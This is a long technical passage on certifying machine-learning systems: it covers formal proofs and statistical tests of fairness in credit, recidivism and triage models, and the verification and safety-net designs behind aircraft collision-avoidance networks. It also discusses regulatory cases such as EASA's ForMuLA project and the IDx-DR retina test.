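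Certificates for biased output are narrow in scope. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for language models that grade other models' answers. The method adds random noise to the grades and bounds how far changes in the context can shift them. The guarantee holds only for one fixed batch of comparisons and the kinds of change chosen for the test, not for new contexts. It would not show that a medical chatbot treats women and men alike.

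*Noisy but Valid* (2026) deals with a related problem, the judge's own mistakes. It uses examples labelled by people to allow for these mistakes when certifying a model's reliability, and its tests include data on toxic language and hate speech. If the labellers were biased, the certificate reflects their bias. The paper warns against relying too heavily on statistical certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

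*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) presents the closest of these certificates to medicine. The certificate covers only decisions in which the model's margin exceeds a threshold, and bounds how often those decisions differ from a reference model's. If the bound is 2% and the reference model is wrong in 5% of the same cases, the certified decisions could be wrong in up to 7%. The guarantee also assumes that patients are independent draws from one population, so it may not hold at another hospital. An exact guarantee needs separate groups of patients for setting up the candidate thresholds and calculating the bounds, but the main reported certificate uses the same patients for both.

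None of these certificates guarantees that free-form medical advice is correct. A classifier's answer can be checked against the right label, but a paragraph of advice can be mostly right and still omit an essential warning, and two differently worded replies can be equally safe. Someone has to define dangerous advice and judge each reply, and the certificate can be no more reliable than those judgements.

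A more modest certificate bounds how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. If doctors read 3,000 replies to questions drawn at random from real use and find none dangerous, the rate of replies they would call dangerous is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. At ten minutes per reply, the review would take 500 hours. If the doctors overlook a fifth of the dangerous replies, the bound on the true rate rises to one in 800. An AI judge would be cheaper, but if it had learned the same medical errors as the chatbot, it would tend to approve the dangerous replies those errors produce.

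## Benchmark experiments on proving fairness

Only an exact proof can show that a model never treats similar people differently, since sampling can at most show that this is rare. Individual fairness involves two people, so the verifier has to analyze both at once.

### Joining two copies of a network

The usual method is to give the verifier two copies of the network, joined into one larger network. Each copy receives one person's data. Constraints require the two people to differ in sex and to match on every other attribute, either exactly or within the tolerance. The verifier then searches for inputs on which the copies give different answers. Any it finds describe two people whom the model treats unequally. If it proves that none exist, the model is fair across the whole permitted range of inputs.

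The invented triage model adds 0.4 to men's scores. The verifier searches for a woman's score below zero that would be above zero for a matching man, and soon finds one, such as −0.2. If only decisions with a confidence above 0.60 count, the verifier proves that no such score exists.

A neural network also needs case splitting, and the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs. Going from 50 ReLUs to 100 raises the number of combinations of states from about 10¹⁵ to about 10³⁰. Far fewer matter in practice, because the two people are almost identical and most ReLUs are in the same state in both copies. The size of the input region is a more serious problem. Unlike a local robustness proof, a fairness proof has to cover every possible applicant, so few ReLUs stay permanently active or inactive. Gupta and colleagues write that verification usually fails beyond 1,000 neurons. That limit is out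 of date for local robustness but probably still a fair guide for proofs over all inputs.

### Proofs for credit and recidivism models

Athavale and colleagues added this method to the verifier Marabou. Marabou cannot directly express the condition that the two answers differ, so their program runs a separate check for each class to see whether the first copy can output that class while the second outputs another.

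The experiments used networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on four public datasets. The first describes 1,000 credit applicants in Germany, and the second contains American census records, which the network uses to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. The third covers about 27,000 law students up to the bar exam, and the fourth contains the data on criminal defendants behind the COMPAS dispute. All four networks were tested for robustness, but only two for fairness.

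| Network | Protected attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Sex | 0.5 | Proved fair | 10 seconds |
| Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved fair | 11 seconds |
| Recidivism | Sex | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 seconds |
| Recidivism | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 seconds |
| Recidivism | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 seconds |
| Recidivism | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved fair | 171 minutes |

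The proof at 0.999 took about 400 times as long as finding the counterexample at 0.99. A search can stop at the first counterexample, while a proof has to cover every case.

The credit proofs cover practically every applicant, because a two-class model's confidence is never below 0.5. But the network is right about only 71% of applicants, and 70% of the people in the table are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would be almost as accurate and perfectly fair. The credit network may therefore pass the fairness test largely because it approves almost everyone. The robustness results raise a similar suspicion about the law-school network, which Athavale and colleagues report is globally robust for confidence above 0.5. If that holds all the way down to 0.5, no change in a student's exam scores or grades ever alters the prediction. The network's 94% accuracy doesn't rule this out,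 because the great majority of the students passed.

The recidivism network is a better test, and it did worse. For sex, Athavale and colleagues found counterexamples at every confidence level they tried. For ethnicity, they reported a counterexample at 0.99, but when they ran the network on that pair of defendants, its actual confidence was 0.969. For ethnicity, the network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and, by their analysis, fair above 0.999, while the range in between is undecided.

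### Confidence thresholds and the softmax approximation

Athavale and colleagues don't report how many defendants the proof covers, meaning those who get a decision with a confidence above 0.999, although running the network once over its test data would show this in seconds. The number is probably close to zero. If such confidence were justified, the network would misclassify only one in 1,000 of these people, although it misclassifies 26% of people overall. Nobody can predict crime that reliably. If the network often produces such scores, it is overconfident, and the threshold no longer separates clear decisions from close ones. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can be "vacuously safe", but treat poor calibration as a separate problem.

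The threshold also makes the proof harder, because softmax uses exponentials and Marabou handles only functions made of straight pieces. With two classes, the confidence is an S-shaped function of the difference between the two scores, which Athavale and colleagues replace with 35 straight segments. With more classes, they use only the top score's lead over the runner-up. If the lead is d and there are n classes, the true confidence lies between

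1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−d)) and 1/(1 + e^(−d))

It is at the lower end when all the other classes tie with the runner-up, and near the upper end when the rest score far below it. Athavale and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)²

plus twice the error of the straight segments. The main term is zero for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five (a common number of triage levels) and 0.5 for ten. To certify fairness at some confidence, the verifier has to prove it at a threshold lower by this amount. With ten classes, a certificate for 0.95 would need a proof at 0.45, but their soundness theorem applies only above 0.5. They say that the method can handle between two and five classes.

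The segments also matter when the threshold is extreme. The implementation allows them an error of 0.005, which the formula doubles to 0.01, ten times the distance between 0.999 and certainty. The margin of 0.171 that Athavale and colleagues use for the recidivism network is based on a much smaller error, so an authority should ask them to repeat the proof with finer segments.

The limit on the number of classes comes from the approximation, not from fairness itself. With any number of classes, a confidence above κ requires a lead of more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is 2.94 for κ = 0.95. A verifier could therefore ignore softmax and prove fairness for every input with such a lead. The proof would still be sound, but it would be harder to obtain because, with ten classes, it would also have to cover some inputs with a confidence as low as 0.68. Zhao and colleagues use the same conversion for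 models with two classes, where it is exact.

### How common the unfair decisions are

Zhao and colleagues calculate the share of inputs that get an unfair decision from a tree ensemble, a model that adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each tree checks a few conditions, such as whether income is above a certain amount. Together, these conditions divide the space of inputs into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same score. Their program, BoxQTE, searches for pairs of boxes with opposite decisions that two matching people could fall into, and adds up the space they occupy. It keeps an upper and a lower limit on the answer as it runs, so a user can stop early and still have a valid range.

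They tested ensembles of 50 trees, each at most three questions deep, on five tables. These are some of the results for people who match exactly on everything except the protected attribute, with no confidence threshold:

| Data | Protected attribute | Share of inputs with an unfair decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Sex | 0% | under 0.1 seconds |
| Census income | Race | 0% | under 0.1 seconds |
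| Census income | Age | 0.36% | 26 seconds |
| Bank marketing | Age | 8.17% | 102 seconds |
| Recidivism | Sex | 1.46% | 34 seconds |
| German credit | Sex | 2.19% | 31 seconds |
| German credit | Age | 0.04% | 27 seconds |

The instant proofs for the census model suggest that its trees never split on sex or race. They can still use a proxy for sex, since the standard census table also records whether someone is a husband or a wife.

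On the credit model, where the unfair region was 0.04%, an exact method found far more examples of unfair decisions than testing did. Four tools that search for such decisions without proving anything ran for an hour each, and the best found 1,930 examples. BoxQTE mapped the whole unfair region in 27 seconds, then drew almost a million examples from it in another five seconds. As before, these percentages are shares of possible inputs, not of real applicants.

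Allowing numerical attributes to differ by up to 10% of their range made the task harder, and the slowest case took over nine minutes. The time also rises steeply with the number and depth of the trees. That may not matter for these datasets, because Zhao and colleagues found that larger ensembles were not much more accurate. They also cite evidence that tree ensembles do better than neural networks on tabular data. A hospital model that uses vital signs and blood tests might therefore be small enough for this kind of analysis.

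*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) combines testing and proof. Its method turns a neural network's path of calculations for a particular input into constraints, then uses a solver to explore other paths. Even on networks built to be fair, the number of paths and the computation needed to solve the constraints limited how far the method could scale.

### Repairing an unfair network

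Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, alter a trained network so that it is provably fair around 100 chosen people. For each person, the program bounds the values that reach the last layer when the protected attribute changes, and adjusts the earlier layers to narrow those bounds. It then looks for the smallest change to the last layer that keeps each person's whole range of scores on one side of zero, so that everyone similar to that person gets the same decision.

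The repair took an average of 18 seconds and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. The table shows five of the nine single-attribute repairs. A decision counts as unfair if changing only the protected attribute would change it.

| Data | Protected attribute | Unfair decisions in the full data, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | Age | 44.9%, 0.5% | 73.9%, 70.3% |
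| Recidivism | Race | 8.8%, 0% | 73.9%, 72.5% |
| Census income | Race | 4.2%, 1.5% | 85.2%, 82.1% |
| German credit | Sex | 2.6%, 0% | 72.7%, 69.7% |
| German credit | Age | 2.9%, 0% | 72.7%, 69.7% |

The proof covers only the 100 chosen people and those similar to them. The percentages for everyone else are measurements. On average, this method removed 96% of the unfair decisions in the data, compared with 71% for the best rival method. Ma and colleagues also used four automated tools that search for unfair decisions. For race in the census data, one tool found 74% as many after the repair as before. There can therefore be many unfair decisions elsewhere even when the rate in ordinary data is low, and new applicants may be among those affected.

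The credit results are as suspect as the earlier credit proofs. Both repaired networks have the same accuracy, 69.67%, and neither made an unfair decision on any of 100,000 random inputs. A network that approved everyone would produce much the same figures. Counting the applicants each network rejects would show whether the repair had made it do so.

The method also doesn't take into account which decision is right. For each chosen person, the program can set the decision to "yes" or "no", and it picks the combination that changes the last layer least. In a triage model, a man classed as urgent and an otherwise identical woman told to wait could both end up waiting. A clinical version should allow only repairs that resolve the disagreement in favour of urgent care, which is a simple constraint to add. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead proposes making fairness part of the original training.

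### Checking decisions as they are made

Checking a single decision is much easier than proving a property of the whole model. If the fairness definition only compares people who are identical except for sex, a program can run the model once with each value and compare the answers. Ma and colleagues check their repairs this way whenever the number of similar people is finite. A hospital could do it for every patient and treat anyone with conflicting answers as urgent. This would guarantee exact individual fairness for sex without a verifier. A proof in advance would still be useful for showing that such conflicts can't occur or are too rare to overwhelm the staff.

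This check compares each patient with an imaginary twin, whereas the monitor that Gupta and colleagues built compares real people with one another. On the recidivism data, it flagged 1.8% of the decisions of one ordinary network and 55.4% of those of another, taken from a different earlier study. On the census data, the figures were 0.1% and 23.2%. The monitor needed at most about five milliseconds per decision on these tabular datasets. Because it uses only inputs and outputs, the size of the model hardly matters, and Gupta and colleagues also ran it on image classifiers with more than 350 million parameters.

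Each alarm comes with the earlier cases that conflict with the new one, so an expert can review them. In an emergency department, that could mean calling back a patient whom the model had wrongly classified as able to wait. A late correction does little harm in lending, but it may come too late to help a patient with sepsis.

### Certificates of group fairness

A certificate of group fairness requires a description of the population as well as the model. FairSquare, a tool from 2017, takes one program that makes the decisions and another that generates people with realistic combinations of attributes. It then tries to prove that the groups' decision rates are close enough. The proof is exact, but it holds only for the generated population. If the second program gives older women the wrong distribution of blood pressure, the proof doesn't establish that the model is fair to real older women.

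The alternative is to use a sample of real people. Suppose a triage model misses 20% of emergencies in both women and men, and testers examine n emergencies of each sex. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two miss rates is about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8/n)

With 1,000 emergencies of each sex, this is 3.5 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 12,300 of each. If one woman in ten who comes to the department needs urgent care, the testers would have to follow about 123,000 women.

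Even a perfect measurement applies only to the population sampled. A model might miss 10% of obvious emergencies and 50% of subtle ones, regardless of the patient's sex. At one hospital, a quarter of emergencies are subtle among both women and men, so the model misses 20% in each group. At another, half of the women's emergencies are subtle, perhaps because the hospital treats more older women, so the model misses 30% of women's emergencies and still 20% of men's. The model's weights are the same at both hospitals, and changing a patient's sex would not change any decision, but a certificate of equal miss rates that was true at the first hospital would be false at the second.

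A certificate could allow for such changes. If up to 5% of the emergencies in each group are of a new kind, each miss rate can move by up to 5 points and the gap between them by up to 10. A certified limit of 2 points on the gap would then rise to 12, which is too weak to be useful. Measuring again at each hospital, and at regular intervals, would probably work better than trying to prove fairness for every population in advance.

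A further limitation is that a model can be fair on average and still treat groups unequally in a short run of decisions (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026, *Energy Shields for Fairness*). For example, if a model labels 20% of women and 20% of men as urgent on average, and a ward sees 25 of each, the shares labelled urgent will differ by more than 15 percentage points about one time in five.

Their solution is a program, called a shield, that monitors the decisions and sometimes reverses one. The further the record drifts from the target, the more likely the shield is to reverse a decision. In the simplest case there is one target rate. If a model outputs yes 65% of the time and the target is 50%, the shield must keep reversing about 23% of the yes decisions, because 0.65 × (1 − 0.23) ≈ 0.50. Cano and colleagues prove that with suitable settings the long-run rate reaches the target. They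 also bound the probability that the rate leaves a wider range in the meantime.

The two-group tests of the shield used the census, credit and recidivism tables, with 500 people for each result. The average final gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions was 2.6 points, against 3.6 and 7.2 for two earlier shields. The shield reversed about 25 decisions to achieve this. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the model's rate of positive decisions stays the same, though the shield can estimate that rate as it runs. If the rate keeps changing unpredictably, because the population shifts or the developer retrains the model, the shield can keep the long-run record within a range but can't guarantee that it reaches the target.

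Reversing decisions at random might be acceptable for online advertisements, Cano and colleagues' main example, but it would be dangerous in triage. In the earlier emergency department example, the model classified 170 of 1,000 women and 240 of 1,000 men as urgent. A shield could equalise these numbers by moving 70 randomly chosen men from the urgent list to the waiting room, but about 47 of them would need urgent care. Moving 70 women from the waiting room to the urgent list would be safer, though it would reach fewer than two of the 20 women whose emergencies the model had missed. A shield that equalised miss rates would suit triage better, but it would require data on who really needed urgent care, which the hospital usually learns only afterwards.

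### The distance to clinical and driving systems

None of these experiments uses clinical or driving data, and a search of recent preprints found no fairness proof on clinical data. The studies reuse the same few tables, which are useful for comparing verifiers, but a mistake on them harms nobody. The census records date from 1994 and the law-school records from 1991 to 1997, so even a perfect proof about group rates in these tables would describe a population that has since changed.

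For hospital models that read tables of measurements, writing the fairness rule is probably a bigger obstacle than model size. Some of these models, such as Epic's first sepsis model, are simpler than the credit networks. In lending, a blanket rule that sex must not change the decision is often reasonable, but in medicine it would forbid useful distinctions such as sex-specific thresholds in heart attack tests. A convincing clinical study would need doctors to write a narrower rule before the verifier runs, and would have to report how many real patients the proof covers.

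Driving systems present the same obstacle as X-rays, because a camera image has no field for a person's age or skin colour that could be set differently for two copies of the network. A car's vision network is also probably far too large for a proof covering all possible pictures. Testers could instead compare how often the system misses children and adults under the same conditions, which requires labelled pictures but no verifier.

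Biased labels are a problem even for small models. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) slightly alters copies of the training data to test how biased labels could have affected a prediction. Its experiments also use standard fairness tables. In a hospital, the same method could show whether a woman's "can wait" rating depends on a few past cases in which staff may have missed an emergency. Joining two copies of the trained network can't reveal this, because both learned from the same labels.

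## Attempts to certify real components

Manufacturers have begun to take neural networks through real approval processes, and aviation has gone furthest. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Darren Cofer, 2023) describes two routes open to companies such as Cofer's own, the aircraft electronics maker Collins Aerospace. A company can choose a function whose failure has little effect, so that the authority requires less evidence. Or it can choose a network with a few simple inputs, because engineers can examine such a network closely enough to justify using it even where a failure could kill. Neither route is open to a network that must find obstacles in camera images for a pilotless aircraft.

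### The cruise-level adviser

Collins chose a low-risk application, its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to pilots. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the function has design assurance level D, the level for failures with minor effects.

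The low risk was deliberate and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, let Collins and the FAA work out what evidence a network needs without exposing flights to much danger. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the function wasn't a new capability and that the goal was "to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA took more than a year.

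Level D also avoids the requirements that neural networks cannot meet. Cofer describes software at this level as a black box. The applicant tests whether it meets its requirements, but says very little about how it works and doesn't have to rule out unintended functions. The coverage rule, which a network satisfies trivially, applies only at level C and above.

Instead of traceable code, Collins gave the FAA test results for accuracy and reliability and described the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and procedure. The FAA accepted this as a means of compliance and recorded the agreement in an "issue paper", a document that settles how an applicant will handle a novel question. Bezzecchi and colleagues list no formal proof among the evidence.

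An approved means of compliance establishes which evidence the FAA will accept, but the applicant must still supply that evidence for its product. The agreement covers several of the FAA's equipment standards, so it is more than a one-off exception. However, it gives little indication of what the FAA would want for a function whose failure could cause a crash.

### Networks in place of the collision-avoidance table

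ACAS Xu, the test case for Reluplex, is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It can report that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible situations with known probabilities. They used this model to compute a score for every advisory in every situation on a grid. The system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

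The resulting tables are too large for an aircraft. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the raw scores fill hundreds of gigabytes, and the ACAS Xu table still exceeds 2 GB after engineers thinned it about 180-fold. A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks take up 2.4 MB, according to *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021). Each has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Two other quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network to run.

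Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks, which could give a wrong advisory between the tested situations. They used Reluplex to check ten properties. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and that one network always advises a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Another property was false. When the aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, a network should have repeated that advisory or reported no conflict, but Reluplex found a case in which it did neither.

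Even the successful proofs cover little of what the table contains. The property about an aircraft directly ahead applies only at high speeds and at distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. It also rules out just one of the five advisories, so a network could satisfy it and still advise a turn in the wrong direction. Adding more properties helps, but each one covers only a danger somebody thought of. A network that imitates a table has an unusually clear specification because it should give the same advisory as the table in every situation, and ten properties fall far short of that.

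Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, asked instead whether the aircraft could collide. They used verifiers to find which advisories a network could give in each small region of situations, calculated every situation the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this until the end of the encounter. They proved safety for networks inspired by ACAS X that advise either turns or changes in vertical speed.

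This result bears more directly on safety than agreement with the table does, since the table could be wrong. But the result assumes limits on how the two aircraft move. When Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed those limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe, though they could restore the guarantee by modifying the system, for example to alert more readily. An authority would have to judge whether real pilots and aircraft stay within the limits.

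### Safety nets

A "safety net" guarantees that a network agrees with the table at every grid point. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, builds one in three steps. Engineers train a network on every point in the table. They then run the network on each point and compare its advisory with the table's. They store every point where the two differ, along with the correct advisory, in a list of exceptions. In flight, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and checks the list for that point. If the point isn't there, the software runs the network.

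The guarantee holds however bad the network is, because a worse network only makes the list longer. The network is trained on all the available data with the aim of memorising it, because the grid contains no new points. This would normally be a mistake, since a network can memorise examples without learning to handle new ones.

The study tested the design on two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

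| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points in all | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the exception lists | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Time per advisory on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both systems would fit into a flight computer's memory (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte), and both are easily fast enough, since ACAS X updates its advice about once a second.

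The study compares these sizes with the 4 GiB needed for the table-based system, a reduction of almost a thousandfold for HCAS. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than ACAS Xu. A plain list of the best advisory at each grid point, with one byte per point, would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. The list would give exactly the same answers as the safety net, with less memory and no neural network. The study estimates that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but the plain list for VCAS would take 17 MiB at half a byte per point.

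The network could be worth having at full scale, where a plain list would be too large. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Covering the real range of speeds and distances would take about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of ACAS Xu, according to the study, compared with 53,792 for each part of HCAS. If the network were wrong at the same rate as in HCAS, and each exception took 13 bytes, the exceptions would fill 55 MB per part and more than 2 GB for 40 parts, which would again be too much for the flight computer. A full-scale safety net therefore needs a more accurate network or better compression. The study's sizes, by its own account, can't be used to predict those of a production system.

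Rounding is another weakness. HCAS has 41 grid values for each angle, about 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, a 4.5-degree shift misplaces the aircraft by nearly 800 feet. The original system blends the scores of neighbouring grid points instead, so the safety net can give different advice whenever the aircraft is between points.

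An earlier safety net from 2021, which the study describes, used formal verification to cover the space between grid points. Its developers divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes. For each box, they used a verifier to try to prove that the network could give only advisories consistent with the table, and they added any box they couldn't prove to the exceptions. This method suits a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", because an unknown result uses a little memory but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The exceptions took up only 162 kB in one configuration, but the networks took up 122 MB, and the proofs covered only one pair of aircraft speeds.

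Checking every grid point is feasible only for networks with few inputs, which rules out those that process camera images. With 40 values per input, four inputs give 2.6 million combinations, seven give 164 billion and ten give about 10¹⁶. At a million combinations per second, a computer would need three seconds, two days and over 300 years, respectively. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposed this kind of check for the ACAS Xu networks, with an added layer that rounds the inputs before the network processes them.

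The safety net also needs a table of correct answers. Within minutes, an engineer could run the invented triage model from earlier on every combination of age, sex, heart rate and oxygen level, but nobody has a table showing which of those patients need urgent care. Finally, the check has to use the flight computer's exact arithmetic, because a rounding difference could change the answer at a point the engineers left off the list.

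### ForMuLA and later work on industrial networks

In a project called ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins examined which of EASA's learning assurance objectives formal methods could help to meet. Learning assurance is the planned work of finding and correcting errors in a training process. The test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, for maintenance staff on the ground. EASA published the results in April 2023.

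EASA concluded that formal methods could provide evidence about stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The first two terms have particular meanings in aviation engineering. As Cofer defines them, stability concerns small changes around the training examples, which is close to local robustness as defined earlier, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. For intended behaviour, the project checked monotonicity, for example that the estimated remaining life does not rise when signs of wear increase. Evidence about the quality of the training data had to come from statistics rather than proof.

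Another objective is generalisation, which Cofer explains as how the network responds to inputs between the training examples. EASA asks applicants for a numerical bound on the error, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that the usual statistical bounds are too loose to be useful for large networks. A safety net avoids the problem because its error is zero at every grid point. Collins has a method for networks without one. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière (2025) divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a limit throughout each region.

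Suppose the best cruising altitude in some region of inputs lies between 34,000 and 34,400 feet, and a verifier proves that the network's answer there lies between 33,900 and 34,500 feet. The error can then never exceed 500 feet. If the limit is 300 feet, the engineers generate more data there and divide the region into smaller ones, where both ranges are narrower. Clavière reports that this worked for a real avionics function. The method suits networks that imitate a known calculation with few inputs, because the engineers must know the right answer throughout a region.

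The bearing networks are too large for this method. The versions in the verification competition have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, according to Ladner and colleagues. Nobody can divide a space with 400 dimensions into small regions, so proofs about these networks concern limited changes around particular examples. EASA said that formal tools needed further development before they could handle larger models. The competition also includes a Collins network with 1.2 million inputs, about the number of colour values in a 640 by 640 pixel photo. Its benchmark has only six questions, with an hour allowed for each.

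With hundreds of inputs, it matters how engineers describe the operational design domain to the verifier. The convex hull that Liu proposes in place of separate ranges consists of every weighted average of the training examples x₁ to xₙ:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, where no λ is negative and all of them add up to 1

These conditions are linear, so current verifiers can handle them directly. Even with two inputs, the hull can be much smaller than the box given by their separate ranges. Suppose two temperature sensors on one bearing give readings from 20 to 100 degrees and always agree to within 5 degrees. The box includes the case where one sensor reads 20 degrees and the other reads 100, but the hull covers at most 12% of the box.

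A tighter description of the input domain makes proofs easier, but it also calls for caution because the hull depends on the training data. A company that collected too little data would get a smaller domain and an easier proof. The certificate would still be valid within the hull, but the aircraft would need a monitor to detect sensor readings outside it.

Verifiers have also found mistakes in industrial networks. Cofer describes a Boeing collision-avoidance network that was analysed with Marabou. When two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as intended. But in some cases it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Such a counterexample may be more useful than a proof to a company still developing its network, because it shows the engineers what to correct.

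### Conventional fallbacks

Collins has also demonstrated a design in which safety doesn't depend on the neural network being right. The network and a conventional backup planner each produce a plan for avoiding another aircraft. Ordinary software predicts where both aircraft will go, checks whether each plan keeps them far enough apart, and switches to the backup if the network's plan is unsafe. Cofer reports that the demonstrations included a moving storm cell and a network with deliberate defects. Aviation engineers call this design run-time assurance, and the industry standard ASTM F3269 describes it.

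The advantage is clear from a calculation like Rushby's:

P(unsafe plan flown) ≤ P(network's plan is unsafe) × P(fallback fails, given that the network's plan is unsafe)

To meet the limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours, a network that produces an unsafe plan once in 1,000 hours needs a fallback that fails in at most one in a million such cases. Testing for 3,000 hours without an unsafe plan would be enough to establish the network's rate. The checking software and the backup planner must meet a much harder requirement, but engineers can write and certify them by conventional methods, including formal proof.

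As with separately written programs, the two planners may not fail independently. If the other aircraft turns unexpectedly, both could fail. Both also rely on the same reports of that aircraft's position, so a false report could make two bad plans look safe. The system must also switch to the backup early enough for it to act.

A safety net is a simpler kind of fallback, since the exception list replaces the network's answer wherever engineers know that answer is wrong. Both methods are harder to apply to vision systems. Software can check whether a planned path leads too close to a known aircraft, but it can't tell from the network's output that the network has overlooked a pedestrian. A car would need a separate sensor, such as radar, and someone would have to show that it detects the pedestrians the camera misses.

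### An audit catalogue and an autonomous eye test

Outside aviation, certification relies mostly on statistics. In 2025, the inspection and certification company TÜV Austria and AI researchers published an audit catalogue for machine-learning systems. It covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. Its central concept, "functional trustworthiness", ties a certificate to a precisely described use. The applicant must define the application domain exactly enough that a tester can draw random cases from it. The auditor then judges the system on an independent random sample, and the required performance depends on the risk.

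For a mammography product, "women aged 40 to 74 screened at these hospitals" would be a precise domain, whereas "mammograms" would not. The precise version would expose a mismatch like the one in the mammography simulation. The auditors often found vague domains, unnoticed biases and no plans for detecting later changes in the data. They also found data leakage, in which information from the test cases reaches the training process and makes the results look better than they are.

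The best-known medical case is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which is used to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the blood vessels of the eye and can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. In 2018 the FDA authorised it to give a result without a doctor interpreting the images. The result is a recommendation to staff in an ordinary clinic, either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in a year.

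The evidence was a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. An independent reading centre judged who had the disease, using more detailed images than the device received. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the device detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). The targets set in advance were 85% and 82.5%. The device could produce a result for 96% of patients. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that made the device, led the published study, so the reading centre's independence is particularly important.

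A miss rate of 13% is defensible here, though it would be unacceptable in a collision-avoidance system, because about half of Americans with diabetes don't have their eyes examined every year. A test that finds 87% of cases is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise not be examined. But someone who skips a specialist appointment because of a false all-clear is worse off, so the benefit depends on who takes the test.

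A doctor can learn more about the device's use in clinics from the trial than from any robustness proof, but the detection rate remains quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82% to 91%. The device would have failed if an auditor had required 95% confidence that the true rate exceeded 85%. To pass with the same observed rate, the trial would have needed roughly 520 patients with the disease, or about 2,100 participants in all.

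The trial is even weaker evidence of fairness. About 29% of participants were African American, so if the disease was equally common in all groups, only about 57 of them had it. The margin of error on the difference between their detection rate and everyone else's would then be about 10 percentage points. The trial would probably have revealed a very large gap, but it could easily have missed a five-point gap.

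### Comparing the cases

The table sets the cases side by side. "Not stated" means that the accounts cited here give no figure.

| Component | Size of network | Inputs | Effect of a failure | What surrounds the network | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise-level adviser | Compact | Not stated | Minor | Pilot decides | Data records and tests |
| ACAS Xu networks | 45 networks, about 13,000 parameters each | 5 | Possible mid-air collision | No fallback in the networks checked | Proofs of selected properties |
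| HCAS and VCAS safety nets | 49 networks, about 21,000 or 42,000 parameters each | 3 or 4 | Possible mid-air collision | List of exceptions | Check of every grid point |
| Bearing-life estimator | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | 400 to 800 | Badly timed maintenance | Used only on the ground | Proofs around examples, statistics |
| Collins avoidance planner | Not stated | Aircraft positions and flight plan | Possible mid-air collision | Monitor and backup planner | Demonstrations |
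| Retina test | Not stated | Photographs of both eyes | Possible loss of sight | Specialist sees referred patients | Clinical trial |

The two components that authorities accepted, the cruise-level adviser and the retina test, had no reported formal proof. The authorities accepted testing as evidence because a failure of the adviser has only minor effects, and because the retina test's errors are frequent enough to measure in a trial. Formal methods contributed most to the ACAS networks, whose failures can kill and are too rare to measure, but that work is still research on prototypes.

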